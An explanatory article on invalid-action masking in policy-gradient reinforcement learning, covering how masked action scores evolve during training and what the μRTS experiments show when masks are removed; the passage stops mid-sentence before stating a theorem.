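# What happens when invalid-action masks are removed from a trained policy

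## Action masks and what it means to remove one

An action mask is a list of the actions that a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, may take at a given moment. While the mask is in place, every other action has a probability of practically zero. Removing the mask means running the trained agent without the list, so that it chooses among all the actions its neural network can output, including some it never had a chance to try in that situation.

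### Scores, probabilities and training

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, describes a loop in which an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rewards from a whole episode, such as one game, add up to the return, which training aims to maximize. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. When masks are used, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a state and produces a probability for each action.

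The network arrives at those probabilities in two steps. Its last layer gives each action a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. A function called the softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

In this formula, z_a is the score of action a, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action b. A higher score gives a higher probability, and no finite score gives a probability of exactly zero.

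*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a small example. The agent is in a state with four actions, and its network gives each a score of 1.0, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the rules forbid the third action in this state, the masking code replaces its score with a large negative number, such as minus one hundred million, just before the softmax. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, so the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

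Masking does not change the network, which still outputs a score of 1.0 for the third action. If the code stops overwriting that score, the action's probability returns to 0.25. The same network therefore gives two policies, one masked and one unmasked. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that overwriting the scores has the same effect as setting the forbidden probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to one. So removing the mask keeps the allowed actions in the same proportions to one another and only lowers their total by the probability that the forbidden actions receive.

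Most research on masks concerns policy-gradient training, which, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains, raises the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return and lowers the probabilities of those that lead to lower return. The agent draws actions at random according to its current policy, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network along the gradient, the direction that makes more rewarding actions more likely. If the agent in the four-action example has no mask, takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient is +0.75 for the first score and −0.25 for each of the other three. Many implementations weight the gradient by the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. With the mask on, a blocked action's score receives zero gradient in the states where the mask blocks it.

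### Why masks exist

A standard neural network has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of legal moves in a game changes from state to state. Designers handle this by combining the actions from all states into one list and giving each action its own output. In any given state, most of these actions are illegal.

The video game Dota 2 shows how far this can go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the system that defeated the game's world champions in April 2019. At each step it chose a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, out of at most 30. It also chose one of 4 delays, one of 189 units as a target and one of 81 positions relative to a unit. Multiplied together, these give 1,837,080 combinations. In the two games against the champions, an average of only 8.1 primary actions were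 available at a time, and the number of available combinations averaged between 8,000 and 80,000 depending on the character. That is less than one twentieth of the list. (In chess, by comparison, a player has about 35 valid moves.)

An untrained agent choosing from the whole list would nearly always pick moves the game does not accept. OpenAI's engineers therefore wrote filters that checked, for example, whether a spell was still recharging or whether a valid target was nearby. The network chose only among the primary actions that passed. The filters could still let through some invalid actions, such as an attack on an invalid target, which the game treated as doing nothing.

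The rules of a game are only one source of masks. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, count an action as valid if it is applicable and safe. An action is applicable if its preconditions hold, so an agent can go down a staircase only if it is standing on one. An action is safe if it does not lead to catastrophe, as stepping into lava would, or break a hard constraint. People can also build their own judgment into a mask, as in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), where the masks encode human knowledge about planning problems. The same code overwrites an action's score whether the action is impossible, dangerous, or one that somebody decided to block.

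The main alternative to masking is an invalid-action penalty. The agent may try any action on the list but loses some reward whenever it picks an invalid one, so it gradually learns to avoid invalid actions. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in μRTS, a minimal strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. On the smallest map (4 × 4 squares), agents with a penalty of 0.01 reached an average return of 40, matching the masked agents. On the three larger maps, the masked agents still reached 40, but no penalty setting averaged more than 1. With a penalty of 1, the agents made almost no invalid choices on most maps, but they also explored very little and collected almost nothing.

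The penalty method may be less fragile than those figures suggest. In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking*, the 2023 study of the same game, agents trained for a million steps instead of half a million, and those with the 0.01 penalty reached returns above 30 on the 10 × 10 map as well. The method still did poorly on bigger maps.

For mask removal, the more important difference is the agent's experience during training. An agent trained with a penalty tries invalid actions and is penalized for them. It acts from its unmasked policy throughout training, so there is no mask to remove. In ordinary masked training, the agent never acts from its unmasked policy. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking* concludes that users should keep the mask on after such training, because the algorithm optimized the masked policy.

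### Sometimes-masked and always-masked actions

A sometimes-masked action is one that the mask blocks in some training states and allows in others. Most game actions are of this kind, such as going down a staircase or opening a door, which is possible only next to a closed door. An always-masked action is one that the mask blocks in every training state. For example, a program might learn to order stock for a warehouse while its mask rules out one supplier throughout training. The network has an output for that supplier, but the program has never ordered from it.

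When the agent goes down a staircase, training raises the score of that action if descending increases reward. The network computes its scores for every state from the same features, the activations of its last shared layer. A change that raises the score on a staircase can therefore also raise it in a corridor, where the mask hides the effect. If the mask is removed, the agent may then try to go downstairs where there are no stairs.

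The policy has learned nothing about the supplier that it could misapply. It has never placed an order there, so the supplier's score reflects the network's random initial weights and whatever training on the other actions did to the shared features. The score doesn't indicate whether the supplier is good or bad.

Whether an action is always-masked depends on the states the agent visited during training, which may be fewer than the rules allow. If an agent never reaches a staircase, the mask blocks the descend action in every state it visits, so the action is always-masked in practice even though the game permits it.

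### Three situations after removal

What a forbidden choice costs depends on the environment, and removing a mask can lead to three quite different situations.

In the mildest case, the environment still refuses the action. If the agent orders an empty square to harvest, for example, nothing happens and the turn is wasted. These lost turns show up as a lower return and a higher count of invalid actions. An agent can waste many turns this way and still finish its task if the episode is long enough.

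In other cases, the action goes through and does harm. If the mask was the only thing that kept the agent out of the lava, the agent can now walk in. The same question arises when someone switches off a shield, a component that blocks actions judged unsafe. Averages are a poor guide in such cases because a single action can be enough to cause harm. An action with a probability of one in a thousand at each step has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a thousand steps.

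The remaining possibility is that the action has become legitimate. The warehouse may now buy from the supplier, which may well be the cheapest. A low probability of choosing the action is then no longer reassuring, because an agent that never places an order loses whatever the new option was worth and collects no experience from which further training could correct the score.

Most experiments on mask removal test only the first situation. Huang and Ontañón removed the masks from agents in μRTS, and the 2023 study did the same in that game, where an order to a square without a usable unit has no effect. These experiments show how often an unmasked policy picks actions that the mask used to block. They provide little evidence about how bad those choices would be in an environment that carried them out, and none about whether an agent would make good use of an action that had become worthwhile.

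### Sampling and greedy choice

The network outputs probabilities, and the program running it must use them to choose one action. It can sample, drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, or choose greedily, always taking the most probable action. Policy-gradient agents sample during training because they need to explore, and OpenAI notes that these agents' policies typically become less random as training goes on. Both methods are common when a trained policy is used. OpenAI Five sampled its moves, and Zabounidis and colleagues sampled in their evaluations. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, a guide that accompanies the Stable-Baselines3 reinforcement learning library, advises users to try the greedy setting when they evaluate an agent, because it often performs better.

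Whether an agent samples its actions or acts greedily makes little difference with a mask on, but it can decide the outcome once the mask is removed, because many small probabilities add up. Suppose a list holds 500 actions, of which 10 are valid, and the network gives the best valid action a score of 5 and every other action a score of 0. With the mask on, an agent that samples takes the best action 94% of the time. With the mask off, each of the 490 invalid actions has a probability of only about 0.15%, but the agent picks one of them 76% of the time. A greedy agent with the same network always takes the best action, with or without the mask.

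Greedy choice is still unsafe. If even one invalid action has the highest score in a state, say 6, a greedy agent picks it every time it is in that state. When the environment refuses the action and the state stays the same, the agent can repeat that choice until the episode ends, whereas an agent that samples would eventually do something else. A greedy agent will also use a newly permitted action only where that action already has the highest score. Results from an agent that samples therefore do not carry over to a greedy one, or vice versa.

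### How masks go missing

Sometimes the information used to compute the mask exists only in the simulator. A simulator can provide a perfect list of the movements a simulated robot arm can make, but Zabounidis and colleagues point out that the same information can be hard to obtain or unavailable on a physical robot. Most of the actions affected are sometimes-masked, and their preconditions still apply after the mask is removed. Choosing one when its preconditions aren't met either wastes the attempt or causes an accident, depending on the machine.

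People also remove masks when they no longer want the rule behind them. A company might drop a purchasing rule, or an operator might decide that a restriction was too cautious. If the old rule held throughout training, the agent can now take an action that was always masked, and in this case its owners want it to use that action well.

A mask can also be removed by accident. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO* documents a masked version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It warns users that they must evaluate their agents with special mask-aware functions instead of the library's ordinary ones. Masks apply automatically during training, but afterwards the user has to pass the current mask with each request for an action. If a programmer passes only the observation, the function by default samples an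 action from the unmasked policy, and the programmer may mistake the resulting poor score for a failure of training.

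## What training does to the score of a masked action

How an agent behaves without its mask depends on the scores its network gives to the actions the mask blocked. In states where the mask blocks an action, the policy loss, which trains the network to favor rewarding actions, does not directly adjust that action's score. The score can still change because the network computes it from features it also uses for other purposes, and because some training methods add loss terms that act on every action.

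### The zero gradient

In the four-action example of Huang and Ontañón, training adjusts the four scores directly. When the agent took the first action without a mask, the gradient was

[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]

With the third action masked, it becomes

[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

Both lines follow from the gradient of the softmax. When the agent takes action a, the gradient of log π(a | s) is 1 − π(a | s) with respect to the score of a and −π(j | s) with respect to the score of any other action j. Training multiplies these gradients by the return or the advantage. The mask raises the probability of each allowed action from 0.25 to 0.33, which gives the entries 0.67 and −0.33.

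The masking code overwrites the third score, so a small change to that score doesn't affect what the agent does. The gradient for that score is therefore exactly zero, even though the masked action's probability is only extremely close to zero.

Zabounidis and colleagues also calculate the average update to each action's score over all the actions an agent might take. It is the action's probability times its advantage. If an agent without a mask gives an invalid action a probability of 0.25, and the action has an advantage of −1, training lowers its score by 0.25 times the learning rate on average. With the mask on, the action's probability is zero, so training neither raises nor lowers its score, whatever the advantage.

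### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Huang and Ontañón's Proposition 1 shows that the gradient computed with the mask on is the policy gradient of the masked policy, so overwriting scores in the middle of the calculation does not make the gradient wrong.

The policy gradient theorem, which justifies this kind of training, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable, meaning that they respond smoothly to small changes in the network's parameters. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, as is the softmax that follows, so the theorem applies to the masked probabilities.

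Proposition 1 covers only the masked policy. Some networks add a separate constant, called a bias, to each action's score. If an action is always masked, adding 100 to its bias or subtracting 100 from it changes no masked probability, so the agent behaves as before, earns the same return and computes the same gradients. Without the mask, the network with the higher bias would choose that action almost every time, and the one with the lower bias would almost never choose it. Masked training does not favor either network, so Proposition 1 puts no limit on how badly the unmasked policy can behave.

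Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant called naive invalid action masking. The agent draws its actions from the masked probabilities, but the training code computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the four-action example, this restores the −0.25 for the third action. This doesn't reliably teach the network to avoid the masked action, or anything else about it, because the size and direction of each change in its score depend on the result of the action the agent took. A good result lowers the masked action's score, and a bad result raises it. If the code uses accurate advantages, which average zero over the masked policy's choices, these changes cancel on average.

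### Features and weights

In most networks, the features and the scores are connected by simple multiplication. For each action a, the last layer holds a list of weights w_a, one for each feature. The network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

Here φ(s) is the list of features in state s. A bias fits the same formula if one of the features always equals 1. A score can change because its weights change, the features change, or both.

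The policy loss never changes the weights w_a of an always-masked action, because their gradient in any state is the score's gradient times the features, and the score's gradient is always zero. Training does change the features to improve the scores of other actions. In many networks, the features are also used to estimate future return, and training that estimate changes them further. After training, the score of an always-masked action therefore combines trained features with untrained weights.

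The scale of the initial weights affects how large such a score can be. Huang and Ontañón used orthogonal initialization, in which the weights are random vectors at right angles to one another as far as possible, with a scale of 1 "for historical reasons". PPO usually uses a much smaller scale for the policy's output layer. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that OpenAI's reference code uses 0.01 for that layer, about 1.41 for the hidden layers, and biases of zero. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Stable-Baselines3 uses the same values by default.

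With orthogonal initialization, the score of an always-masked action cannot exceed the scale times the length of the feature vector. If that vector has a length of 10, the limit is 10 at a scale of 1 and 0.1 at a scale of 0.01. Most scores will be well below the limit, because a random weight vector rarely points in nearly the same direction as the feature vector. In a network with 128 features, the number Huang and Ontañón used, a typical score would be about 0.9 at a scale of 1 and 0.009 at a scale of 0.01.

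With the larger scale, a long list of always-masked actions is likely to include a few with scores well above the typical size by chance. If even one of them outscores the best allowed action, greedy choice will pick a masked action.

Engineers chose the small scale because it makes all actions nearly equally likely at the start, which helps ordinary training. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study that trained more than 250,000 agents, found that how a policy starts out significantly affects its performance, although research papers rarely mention it. The small scores of always-masked actions are a side effect of the small scale.

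### How a score carries over between states

The weights of a sometimes-masked action do change, in the states where the agent may take it. Those same weights also determine its score in the states where the mask blocks it. If the features stay fixed, one average update changes the score in a blocked state s′ by

Δz_a(s′) = η · E_s[ π′(a | s) · A(s, a) · (φ(s) · φ(s′)) ]

In this formula, η is the learning rate, π′ is the masked policy, A is the advantage, and E_s is an average over the states the agent visits. States where the mask blocks the action add nothing, since π′ is zero there. The last factor is the inner product of the two states' feature vectors, which measures how similar their inputs to the last layer are. If it is positive, a positive advantage for the action in a state where it is allowed also raises the action's score in the state where it is blocked.

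As an example with invented numbers, suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and an action's weights start at zero. The agent may take the action in only one state, and training raises its score there to 5. In a second state, where the mask blocks the action, its score will be 4 if the inner product between the two states' features is 0.8, and 2 if the inner product is 0.4.

Suppose also that the best allowed action in the second state has a score of 3. Without a mask, a greedy agent picks the blocked action in the more similar case, where that action scores 4, and the allowed action in the less similar case. An agent that samples between only these two actions picks the blocked one 73% of the time in the more similar case and 27% of the time in the less similar case.

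The two inner products are close to correlations that Zabounidis and colleagues measured between the features of states where an action was valid and states where it was not. The correlation stayed near 0.8 or higher in agents trained with masks, and fell to about 0.4 in agents that also learned to predict which actions were valid. The illustration suggests that the carry-over in ordinary masked networks can be strong, but it does not predict particular scores, because a correlation is not quite an inner product and real weights combine updates from many states.

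Without a mask, the agent would try the action in the second state, find that it fails, and lower the action's score there. Masked training doesn't make this correction. The policy loss also does little to make the network learn features that separate the two states, because the mask prevents the mistake those features would help avoid.

If an action usually turns out badly where it is allowed, its score also falls in similar states where it is masked. Zabounidis and colleagues use the same mechanism in their suppression theorem, which covers agents that train without a mask and become less likely to choose actions they will need later.

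### Other ways the score can change

Some training setups use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, including weights that receive no gradient from the policy loss. This fraction is the learning rate multiplied by a decay coefficient. With the learning rate of 0.0003 that Huang and Ontañón used and a hypothetical coefficient of 0.01, the weights of an always-masked action would shrink by about 26% over 100,000 updates. Decay gradually erases the random differences between actions that have never received training. If a sometimes-masked action stays unavailable for a long time, decay also gradually erases what the agent learned about it.

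Momentum has a briefer effect. Many training algorithms keep moving weights in the direction of recent gradients for a few updates, so the weights of a sometimes-masked action can keep changing after the agent stops visiting states where the action is available.

An entropy bonus can matter more. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and many PPO programs reward it in order to keep the agent exploring. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, include such a term in their training of full-game agents, with a coefficient of 0.01, the same value as in the earlier masking study. If the code computes entropy from the masked probabilities, the scores of blocked actions do not enter into it and receive no gradient. If it uses the unmasked probabilities, each blocked action's score changes in proportion to

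β · π(a | s) · [ −log π(a | s) − H ]

where β is the coefficient and H is the entropy in that state. The bracket is positive for unlikely actions, so the bonus raises their scores.

Suppose that in some state one allowed action has an unmasked probability of 0.97 and three blocked actions have 0.01 each. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 raises each blocked action's score by about 0.0004 times the learning rate per update. The increase is tiny, but it happens every time the agent visits the state, and the policy loss does not counteract it. The longer such training runs, the more of the unmasked probability moves to actions the agent has never tried there. A programmer can cause this by mistakenly passing the unmasked probabilities to the entropy function, and the agent would behave normally while the mask is on.

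### Why an always-masked action keeps the average score

We can determine exactly where an always-masked action ends up in the ranking if the features are fixed, all actions start with the same score in every state, and each training step follows the plain gradient.

The result holds because adding the same number to every allowed score leaves the masked softmax probabilities unchanged. Since such a shift cannot affect the loss, the gradients for the allowed scores must sum to zero, so an increase in one score is matched by an equal net decrease across the others. In the four-action example, the gradients are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which sum to zero apart from rounding.

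In a given state, each action's weight update is its score gradient times the same feature vector. The score gradients of the allowed actions sum to zero, so their weight updates do too, and the updates for the blocked actions are all zero. The sum of all the weight vectors therefore never changes, and if the features are fixed, neither does the average score in any state.

An always-masked action also keeps its initial score, which is exactly the average both before and after training. When the mask is removed, the agent will prefer this untried action to any allowed action that training pushed below the average, but not to one that training raised above it.

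Zabounidis and colleagues prove the zero-sum property for agents without masks, where it covers every action, and show that it still holds with an entropy bonus. Extending the proof to masked agents requires only the fact that masked actions receive no gradient. The argument also holds for single noisy updates and under PPO's limits on how far the policy can move, because both depend on the scores only through the masked probabilities.

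A second illustration, again with invented scores, shows what an average score means in practice. An agent can choose between two allowed actions, one with a score of +6 and one with a score of −6. All masked actions have a score of 0. With the mask on, the agent takes the better action more than 99.999% of the time. With the mask off, the result depends on how many masked actions there are:

| Masked actions | Chance of sampling a masked action | Greedy choice |
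|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.4% | never |
| 98 | 19.5% | never |
| 254 | 38.6% | never |
| 574 | 58.7% | never |

The row sizes come from Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, where the agent must select a square that contains one of its units. Usually only two squares do, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. The scores were not measured in that game, but removing the mask there did reduce performance more on the larger maps.

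In this illustration, each masked action is about 400 times as likely as the allowed action that the agent learned to avoid. With 574 masked actions, the best action's score would need to be about 11 higher than theirs, instead of 6, to keep the chance of sampling any of them below 1%.

Training with a mask exerts little pressure toward such a lead, because it responds only to the differences between allowed scores, and its updates become very small once the masked policy is nearly certain. Suppose the two allowed scores were +2.5 and −2.5. The masked agent would pick the better action 99.3% of the time and might look fully trained. But if 14 masked actions each had a score of 0, removing the mask would give them 53% of the probability in total, so the agent would choose a forbidden action more often than not.

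### How Adam and moving features loosen the result

Real training rarely meets these conditions. Most PPO programs use Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Adam therefore makes larger changes to weights with small gradients than plain gradient training would.

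The weights of an always-masked action still do not move under Adam, since all their gradients are zero, but the other actions' updates no longer sum to zero. In the masked four-action example, Adam's first step changes the allowed scores by almost exactly +1, −1 and −1 times the learning rate, instead of +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The average of the allowed scores falls, which leaves the masked action's score slightly above it.

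The effect is stronger when there are more allowed actions. Suppose there are ten, all equally likely, and the agent takes one and does well. A plain gradient step raises that action's score by 0.9 units and lowers each of the other nine by 0.1, so the chosen action gains 1.0 units on the other allowed actions and 0.9 on the masked ones. Adam's first step raises the chosen action's score by one unit and lowers each of the other nine by one, so the chosen action gains two units on the other allowed actions but only one on the masked ones. Adam's later steps depend on the history of each weight, and the drift could be smaller or go the other way.

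*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) studies the same drift in language models. These models score each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying a list of features by a vector for that token, as a policy network does for its actions. The paper proves that the average of these vectors stays fixed under plain gradient steps, with or without momentum, but generally moves under Adam.

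The movement was large in their experiments. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the average vector ended up 63% to 82% as long as a typical token vector. With a modified version of Adam that uses one shared step size for all tokens, the figure was 1% to 3%. These models predict text from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the percentages do not transfer to a game agent with a few dozen actions. But the average-score result can still fail by a wide margin with a standard training algorithm.

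Moving features cause less trouble than one might expect, provided that the initial weights are small. Plain gradient updates to the weights still sum to zero when the features change, so the average weight vector stays fixed. The difference between an always-masked action's score and the average score is then

φ(s) · (w_a − w̄)

where w_a is the action's initial weight vector, w̄ is the average of all the initial weight vectors, and φ(s) is the list of features after training. If all actions started with identical weights, the difference is zero no matter how the features have changed. With random initial weights, it can be at most the initialization scale times the length of the feature vector, which is little at the usual PPO scale.

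In a typical PPO network, the score of an always-masked action probably stays close to its initial value, near zero, while Adam's updates move the other actions' scores above or below it. If the initialization scale is large, the masked action's rank depends mostly on chance and can change from one state to the next.

### Teaching the network to follow the mask

In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) study an agent that decides the order in which jobs go through a factory's machines. When the agent takes a valid action with a negative advantage, the update lowers that action's score, while masked invalid actions receive no gradient. The paper concludes that masked training punishes poor valid actions more than invalid ones. The average-score result shows the cumulative effect of these updates.

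Their proposed alternative adds a term to the loss that grows with the total probability the network gives to invalid actions:

L_inv = λ · Σ π(a | s), summed over the invalid actions

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The code must compute the penalty from the unmasked probabilities, because masking has already set the probabilities of invalid actions to zero. In the four-action example with λ equal to 1, the penalty lowers the score of the invalid third action by about 0.19 times the learning rate and raises each of the others by about 0.06 times the learning rate. This method needs only a list of the invalid actions in each state, which the mask already provides. The agent doesn't have to try invalid actions, as it would with a penalty in the reward.

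The gradient for each invalid action is proportional to that action's probability, so the correction weakens as the probability falls. With hundreds of invalid actions, each can have a very small probability, and therefore a very small gradient, even when their total probability is still considerable. Choosing λ also involves a trade-off, because a strong penalty can interfere with learning which valid actions are best.

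Lassoued and colleagues want the network to learn only the masks that reflect permanent rules of the factory, such as the order of the steps in a job. They argue that the agent benefits from learning what is possible under those rules. A broken machine will return to service, so they block it with an ordinary mask and leave the network's scores alone. Applying the extra loss to breakdowns as well could have taught the network to avoid machines that it would soon need again.

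The paper's experiments do not show how well the extra loss works. The relevant test compares agents trained with and without a mask for five million steps on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. In the runs without a mask, the simulator replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one. The masked agent learned more steadily and reached a higher reward, which supports masking during training. The paper does not report removing the mask from an agent trained with the extra loss, so it does not measure how much of the factory's rules the network had learned.

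## Removal tests in a small strategy game

Two research groups have trained agents with masks in μRTS and then run the same agents without the masks. Huang and Ontañón found that their agents still earned between 43% and 84% of their usual return, depending on the map. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking* (2023) tested agents trained by the same method for twice as long, and they earned a little on the smallest map and nothing on the other three. The 2023 study also trained agents with masks in two other ways, and when the masks were removed, those agents did much better than the ones trained by Huang and Ontañón's method.

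### The harvesting task

The agent controls a base and a worker in the top left of a square map and tries to harvest resources as fast as it can. It earns a reward of 1 when the worker picks up a load from a mine and another 1 when the worker delivers it to the base. The opponent also has a base and a worker, but they never move. An episode lasts up to 200 steps. Masked agents reach a return of 40 by delivering 20 loads, probably all that the nearest mine holds.

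Each order has eight parts. The first is the square of the unit that will act, called the source unit, and the second is the type of action, such as moving or harvesting. The rest are details such as a direction or the square of a unit to attack. The network has a separate softmax for each part, and the agent draws the parts independently. On the largest map the network outputs 1,188 scores, whereas a single list of all the combinations would have about three billion entries.

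The mask covered only the source unit and the attack target. An agent could still order its worker to harvest in a direction with no mine, and it had to learn from experience that this achieves nothing. Since attacks earn no reward in this task, removing the mask mostly affects the choice of source unit, which is one of the action's eight parts.

Removing a complete mask would probably do more damage, because an order works only if every relevant part is valid. If an unmasked agent got each of four parts right 80% of the time, only 41% of its orders would work. A mask's coverage also matters during training. When Huang and colleagues trained agents for the full game, a mask that left out the details of each action made little difference, while a complete mask improved results considerably.

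The worker travels back and forth over a few squares near the base. Almost all the other squares never hold one of the agent's units, so the mask always blocks the agent from selecting them.

Huang and Ontañón trained their agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on each of four maps. They ran every experiment with four random seeds and averaged the results over the last 10 episodes.

### Returns without the mask

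| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Invalid selections per episode | Share of valid selections | Share if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 81 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 137 | 32% | 2% |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 166 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 151 | 25% | 0.3% |

The invalid selections in the table combine squares without a valid unit (64, 129, 165 and 150 per episode on the four maps) and units that belonged to someone else (18, 8, 1 and 1). The last two columns are calculations that assume full 200-step episodes and two usable units on the map.

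Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with a mask still behave somewhat usefully without it. The unmasked agents selected a valid unit about 5 times as often as random choice would on the smallest map, and about 70 times as often on the largest. Masked training had therefore given the squares with valid units higher scores than most of the squares it never trained on.

The agents could also still harvest. On the 16 × 16 map, they earned a return of 17.3 from about 34 valid selections, or about one reward for every two selections. A worker that completes a round trip every four steps earns rewards at the same rate. The mask had never covered directions or action types, so the agents had learned to choose those by trial and error, and removing the mask did not affect those choices. Most of the lost return came from turns wasted selecting the wrong square.

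Huang and Ontañón also point out that these agents did much better than agents trained with a penalty for invalid actions. This holds on the three larger maps, where the penalty agents had hardly ever found a resource, so the comparison mainly reflects which agents learned to harvest at all.

On the 4 × 4 map, where both kinds of agent learned the task, the result is the opposite. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 earned a return of 40 and made almost no invalid selections. Even agents trained with neither a mask nor a penalty made only about 5 per episode, compared with 81 for the masked agents after removal, though their average return was slightly lower at 30.3. An invalid selection only wasted a turn, but that was enough for them to learn to avoid it.

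### A longer study with worse results

The 2023 study used the same task and maps, also with four seeds, but trained for a million steps. Without the mask, its standard agents earned little reward on the 4 × 4 map and none on the others.

The study refers readers to *Drhou's workspace*, an online project where drhou published logs that include 12 masked runs on the 4 × 4 map. The columns labelled as evaluations appear to hold the tests without the mask. In those columns, the four standard agents earned 1.8, 3, 8.1 and 15.6, an average of about 7, compared with 33.5 in the earlier study. They made invalid selections on between 163 and 195 of their 200 turns.

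Luck with the seeds is an unlikely explanation. If none of Huang and Ontañón's four agents earned more than 40, at most one of them can have earned as little as the best agent in these runs.

The longer training is a plausible cause, because a policy can get worse without the mask while showing no visible change with it. But Huang and Ontañón's results show no sign of this within 500,000 steps. On the 10 × 10 map, the return without the mask first passed 40 about 94% of the way through training, so at least some agents were still doing well near the end. Any general decline would have had to start later.

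The agents also performed differently with the mask on. Huang and Ontañón's agents earned a return of 40 on every map, while the standard agents in the 2023 study averaged about 34, and their returns fluctuated. Huang and Ontañón's training code also rescaled rewards by the running variance of returns, a step that appears to be switched off in the drhou logs. Rescaling can change how accurately an agent estimates advantages, but it is hard to see why this difference alone would ruin the policy once the mask is removed.

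The formula in the 2023 study computes the entropy bonus from the masked probabilities, and nothing in the published results shows that the code did otherwise. Mistakenly using the unmasked probabilities could have a larger effect, especially in a longer training run.

The two groups' agents also made different mistakes on the 4 × 4 map. Huang and Ontañón's agents selected squares without a valid unit 64 times per episode and someone else's unit 18 times. In the 2023 logs, the averages were about 49 and 133, respectively. Such differences could come from the initial weights, since masked training hardly controls which blocked square has the highest score.

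Stable-Baselines3 Contrib also publishes benchmark runs on the two smaller maps, with three seeds each. These runs compare training with and without a mask, so they do not help decide between the two removal studies.

The 2023 results also weaken the case that masked agents outperform penalty agents once the masks are removed. On the 10 × 10 map, penalty agents trained for a million steps earned more than 30, while standard masked agents without their mask earned nothing. Huang and Ontañón's partial success may therefore depend on training details that neither study isolated. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that ordinary masked agents collapse without their masks in more complex games.

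### Three ways to train behind a mask

The 2023 study compares three training methods. In all three, the agent acts from its masked policy, so it never tries a blocked action during training. The methods differ in which probabilities the training code adjusts.

PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates. For every action in the batch, it divides the action's current probability by an earlier probability and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The three methods use different probabilities in the ratio. In the table, π is the unmasked policy, π′ is the masked policy, and "old" marks the policy that collected the batch.

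| Method | Ratio | Return without the mask | Individual 4 × 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | π′(a \| s) / π′_old(a \| s) | slight on 4 × 4, none elsewhere | 1.8, 3, 8.1, 15.6 |
| Naive | π(a \| s) / π_old(a \| s) | about 30 | 1.1, 18.4, 33, 33 |
| Off-policy | π(a \| s) / π′_old(a \| s) | highest of the three | 39.7, 39.9, 39.9, 40 |

The standard method optimizes the masked policy. The naive method, which Huang and Ontañón tried, ignores the mask when computing the gradient. According to the 2023 study, this method has a composite objective because it optimizes the masked and unmasked policies at once.

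The off-policy method is meant to optimize the unmasked policy with data from the masked one. It uses importance sampling, which weights each recorded action by the ratio of its probability under the unmasked policy to its probability under the masked policy. An exact version would multiply these ratios over all the steps of an episode, which would make the results vary greatly. The study instead uses one ratio per step and clips it as PPO does.

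The off-policy agents lost almost no performance on the 4 × 4 map when the masks were removed. They still made 27 to 30 invalid selections per episode, but more than half of these were orders to a unit that was already busy. The study recommends the off-policy method for most tasks and the naive method for more complex ones, because the naive method did best on the 24 × 24 map, with an average return of 37.2.

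In the 4 × 4 logs, the naive runs used no entropy bonus, while the standard and off-policy runs used an entropy coefficient of 0.01. The naive agents may therefore have explored less, and some of the difference between the methods could come from that setting.

An unmasked agent can also fail suddenly. In two of the naive runs, the agents seem to have harvested without a mistake for about 67 steps and then become stuck. Both runs averaged exactly 33, with about 133 selections of someone else's unit and almost none of empty squares.

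The reward probably stopped at 33 because the network's input shows the resources left in a mine only as 0, 1, 2, 3, or "4 or more". If a mine starts with 20 loads, its entry stays the same until the worker picks up the 17th load and three remain. By then the agent has earned 2 for each of the 16 delivered loads and 1 for the load the worker is carrying, a total of 33. The changed input apparently gives the highest score, by a wide margin, to a blocked square, which the mask would have ruled out. The game rejects the order, so nothing on the map changes and the agent repeats the order until the episode ends.

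### What Theorem 1 explains

The 2023 study bases its account of the naive method on a theorem about the difference between the two gradients. Let I(s) be the total unmasked probability of the allowed actions in state s, and B(s) the total for the blocked ones, so that I(s) + B(s) = 1. Theorem 1 then says:

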